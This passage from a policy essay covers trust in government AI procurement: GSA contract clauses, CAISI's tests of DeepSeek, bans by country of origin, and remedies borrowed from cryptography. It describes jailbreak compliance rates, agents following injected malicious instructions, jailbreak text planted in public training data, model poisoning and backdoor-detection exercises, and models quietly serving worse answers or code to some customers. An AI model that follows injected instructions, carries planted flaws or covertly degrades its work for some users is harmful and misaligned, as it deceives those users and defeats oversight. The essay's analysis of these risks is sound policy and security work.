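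The clause also contrasts oddly with what three American security agencies recommended in September, which was to alter suspected distillers' answers without telling them. As a customer, the government wants to be told within a week if its answers get worse, but a small business that a provider has mistaken for a distiller has no such right.

GSA originally proposed something much closer to a ban by nationality. An early draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* quotes the draft's prohibition on "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities". Read literally, this would have excluded Canadian models as well as Chinese ones. Kramarczyk and Robbins report in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI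 Data Safeguarding Requirements* that companies objected that the prohibition covered even open-source data and research.

The final version distinguishes more carefully between open models. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a "fully open" model is one whose weights, code and training data anyone can inspect. For such models, prime contractors don't have to pass the clause's requirements on origin and foreign control down to subcontractors. The exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published, like DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Coder. This distinction seems sensible, because much of the missing evidence would be in the training data.

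Letting a government test the models it buys also carries risks. The GSA's AI acquisitions clause lets agencies assess models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase it doesn't define. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use the clause to drop a supplier whose model gives answers they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks the final text leaves less room for this than earlier drafts did, but still some. If a supplier adjusted its model to please the administration, that would be the kind of influence these rules are supposed to keep out.

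### What the official tests measure

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models for the US government. In September 2025 it published an evaluation comparing DeepSeek's models with American ones on ability, security and censorship.

When CAISI used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had inserted into their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models did.

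These are good reasons for an agency to be careful with DeepSeek, but none of them concerns whether the model treats some users differently from others. CAISI measured how models behave in general, so a model's results on these tests don't show whether it would write worse code for the Treasury than for a bakery.

CAISI could easily add a paired-prompt test, since detecting a gap the size of CrowdStrike's Tibet result takes only about 410 programs per customer. Like the bank in Ohio, the government would know which customer to test for, and agencies could supply the prompts they use. The same test would be worth running on American models, if only to learn how large these gaps are when nobody suspects sabotage.

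### China's restrictions on American technology

Booz Allen argues that an American ban would only match what China already does. Every generative AI service open to the Chinese public needs approval from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and no leading American model has it. Laws from 2017 and 2021 also require Chinese data to stay in the country, which in practice prevents American suppliers from selling to Chinese government customers.

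Booz Allen's description of the DHS order as the mirror image of China's policy is only partly right. Anthropic chooses not to sell Claude in China, so Beijing's approval alone wouldn't make it available there. China's policy is also much stricter in one respect, because its approval system applies to what the general public can use, while the DHS order applies to civil servants.

China justifies its rules for AI services on grounds of national security and "core socialist values", so censorship is openly part of the policy. Its stated concern about hardware is closer to the encryption cases. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The agency cited American lawmakers who wanted exported chips to report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

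Washington and Beijing each suspect the other's products of much the same thing, but neither has published proof. When the DeepSeek order came out, the Chinese foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", a complaint Nvidia could also have made about Beijing.

### Should governments ban models by country of origin?

Booz Allen wants the United States to block Chinese and other untrusted models by default in government and in critical infrastructure such as power and banking. It compares them with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American networks installed because it was cheap. Removing that equipment has cost billions of dollars and is not finished. Booz Allen considers Chinese AI models a much greater threat, because companies are adopting them faster and more widely, and more of the models' code is ending up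 in American software.

There is a reasonable case for this precaution. Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services and keep that help secret, and no existing test can show that a model is free of backdoors. It makes little sense to accept that uncertainty in a weapons system to save money on programming. The precaution is also easier to take now than it will be when more software depends on these models.

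The case for banning models by country of origin is weaker outside the most sensitive systems. In Booz Allen's own tests, Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, yet such a ban would exclude it because of what Qwen3-Coder did. Booz Allen also says that ordinary companies may use untrusted foreign models for sensitive code if someone independent has tested them and the company keeps monitoring them. If those checks are enough for a business, then origin is mostly a substitute for tests that nobody has done yet.

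A supplier's nationality has been a bad guide to whether it can be trusted. Many of Crypto AG's customers trusted it because it was Swiss, and the CIA and the BND exploited that trust. A government that approves anything from a friendly country gives attackers a reason to work through suppliers there.

It is also not always clear where a model comes from. The Chinese company DeepSeek made some of the smaller versions it released with R1 by training Meta's Llama, an American model, on R1's answers. American companies adapt Qwen, a Chinese model, and sell the product under their own names. The DHS order covers products built on DeepSeek, but it does not mention products built on Qwen.

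A model can also pick up a weakness from somebody with no connection to its maker or its maker's government. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator left text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. DeepSeek's R1 model learned from that text, and users could then bypass its safety rules. An American developer that trains on public code faces the same kind of risk.

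The largest gap in these responses is interference at home, which a ban on foreign models does nothing to stop. Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable 5 and the September advice about distillers both came from inside the United States. The US government's supply-chain powers also cover domestic companies. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic on a broad reading of the 2018 supply-chain law that DHS used against DeepSeek (Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*). Law360 suggests that the ruling could make contractors more careful about airing their disputes with the Pentagon, which would be bad for anyone who relies on suppliers to speak up when a government asks them for something improper.

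### Protecting the models that governments do use

Banerjee and Aarne start from the other end. They ask how to keep American models free from tampering, whoever is responsible, and make four proposals:

- Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into AI developers' systems, while private security companies would try to poison leading models.
- NIST would write voluntary standards for protecting a model throughout its development.
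- DHS would set up a centre where developers and security agencies share information about threats.
- The government's advanced research agencies would hire three programme managers, to work on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models in use.

The poisoning exercises look the most useful. Having one company plant a weakness and another try to find it would give a much better idea of how often detection tools fail than Microsoft's tests, which used backdoors it had made itself. Organisers could also include unaltered models to measure how often defenders raise false alarms.

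The break-in exercises are more delicate because an intelligence team that finds a way into a developer's training systems has learned something its own agency might want to use. The Swiss inquiry into Crypto AG similarly noted that the ability to check cipher machines comes with the ability to exploit them. Developers would want a firm rule that the team reports everything it finds, and preferably some outsiders present during the exercises.

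NIST's role depends on whether it can disagree with the security agencies, which it failed to do over Dual_EC_DRBG. Its later reforms were meant to fix that for cryptography. AI standards would need the same protection, including a public record of who proposed what. The standards would also be voluntary, so a developer under quiet pressure from its own government could choose not to follow them.

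Sharing information works best against an outside attacker, because a developer that discovers poisoned data has good reason to warn the others. It works less well if the attacker belongs to the group sharing the information. All four proposals have this limitation to some extent. They come from a report about defending American AI against foreign states and other attackers, and they rely on the American government for much of that defense.

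### Which remedies carry over from cryptography

After Dual_EC_DRBG, cryptographers had some remedies that didn't require trusting anybody. Designers could publish a standard's whole design and derive its constants from a public seed, so that anyone could repeat the calculation. Neither remedy has an exact counterpart for a trained model. Publishing a model's weights lets people run and probe it, but nobody can understand billions of numbers by reading them, as a cryptographer can with a cipher's design.

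Repeating the calculation would mean training the model again, which is very expensive for a large model. Small differences in how computers round and order their arithmetic can also lead to different weights. Even a perfect match would prove only that the weights came from the stated data, not that the data was harmless. Fully open models let people check for harmful data because their data and code are available, so GSA's special treatment of them is a step in the right direction.

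Independent testing carries over better from cryptography to AI, but a certificate covers only what the tester checked. A laboratory certified Juniper's software without noticing that one of its random number generators never ran. Similarly, an AI model may have passed a test for censorship or resistance to hackers without being tested for whether its answers differ between customers. A useful certificate would list the customers and tasks the laboratory compared and the smallest difference it could have detected.

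Provenance records are probably the cheapest improvement. A supplier would state which model it had started from, which version, and who had changed it since, with a checksum for the weights. For software, it would record which model had written which parts. If the contractor with the payroll program had kept such a record, the agency could decide for itself whether the program needed to be checked again. A dishonest supplier can falsify the record, but most suppliers are not part of any plot, and they would do the searching if a popular model turned out to be bad.

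Disclosure duties carry over too, and GSA's seven-day rule is one example. A similar rule for other customers could require a provider to disclose when it deliberately lowers the quality of their answers. Anthropic agreed to do this for Fable 5 after its users protested. Security agencies would object that disclosure tips off distillers. A compromise would be to let the provider delay the notice for a fixed period, or to have an outside auditor check how many innocent customers had received weakened answers.

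The last remedy is to avoid depending on one supplier. A cautious designer can encrypt a message twice, using ciphers from different sources and independent keys, so that an eavesdropper has to break both. Similarly, a second model from a different developer, preferably in a different country, can review the code that the first one wrote. If the reviewer caught 70% of the flawed programs, regardless of the customer, and somebody repaired them, CrowdStrike's figures of 19% and 27.2% would fall to about 5.7% and 8.2%. The gap between the two groups would shrink from about eight points to two and a half, and the Tibetan customer's code would be flawed much less often than the ordinary customer's is now.

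Having a second model review the first one's answers would work less well if both tended to miss the same flaws. Distillation makes that more likely, because a model trained on another's answers may pick up its blind spots. Somebody who planted a flaw would also choose one that reviewers often overlook. Still, a second review is useful whether the first model's mistakes come from sabotage, political training or carelessness, and a company can start without waiting for a government to decide which countries to trust.
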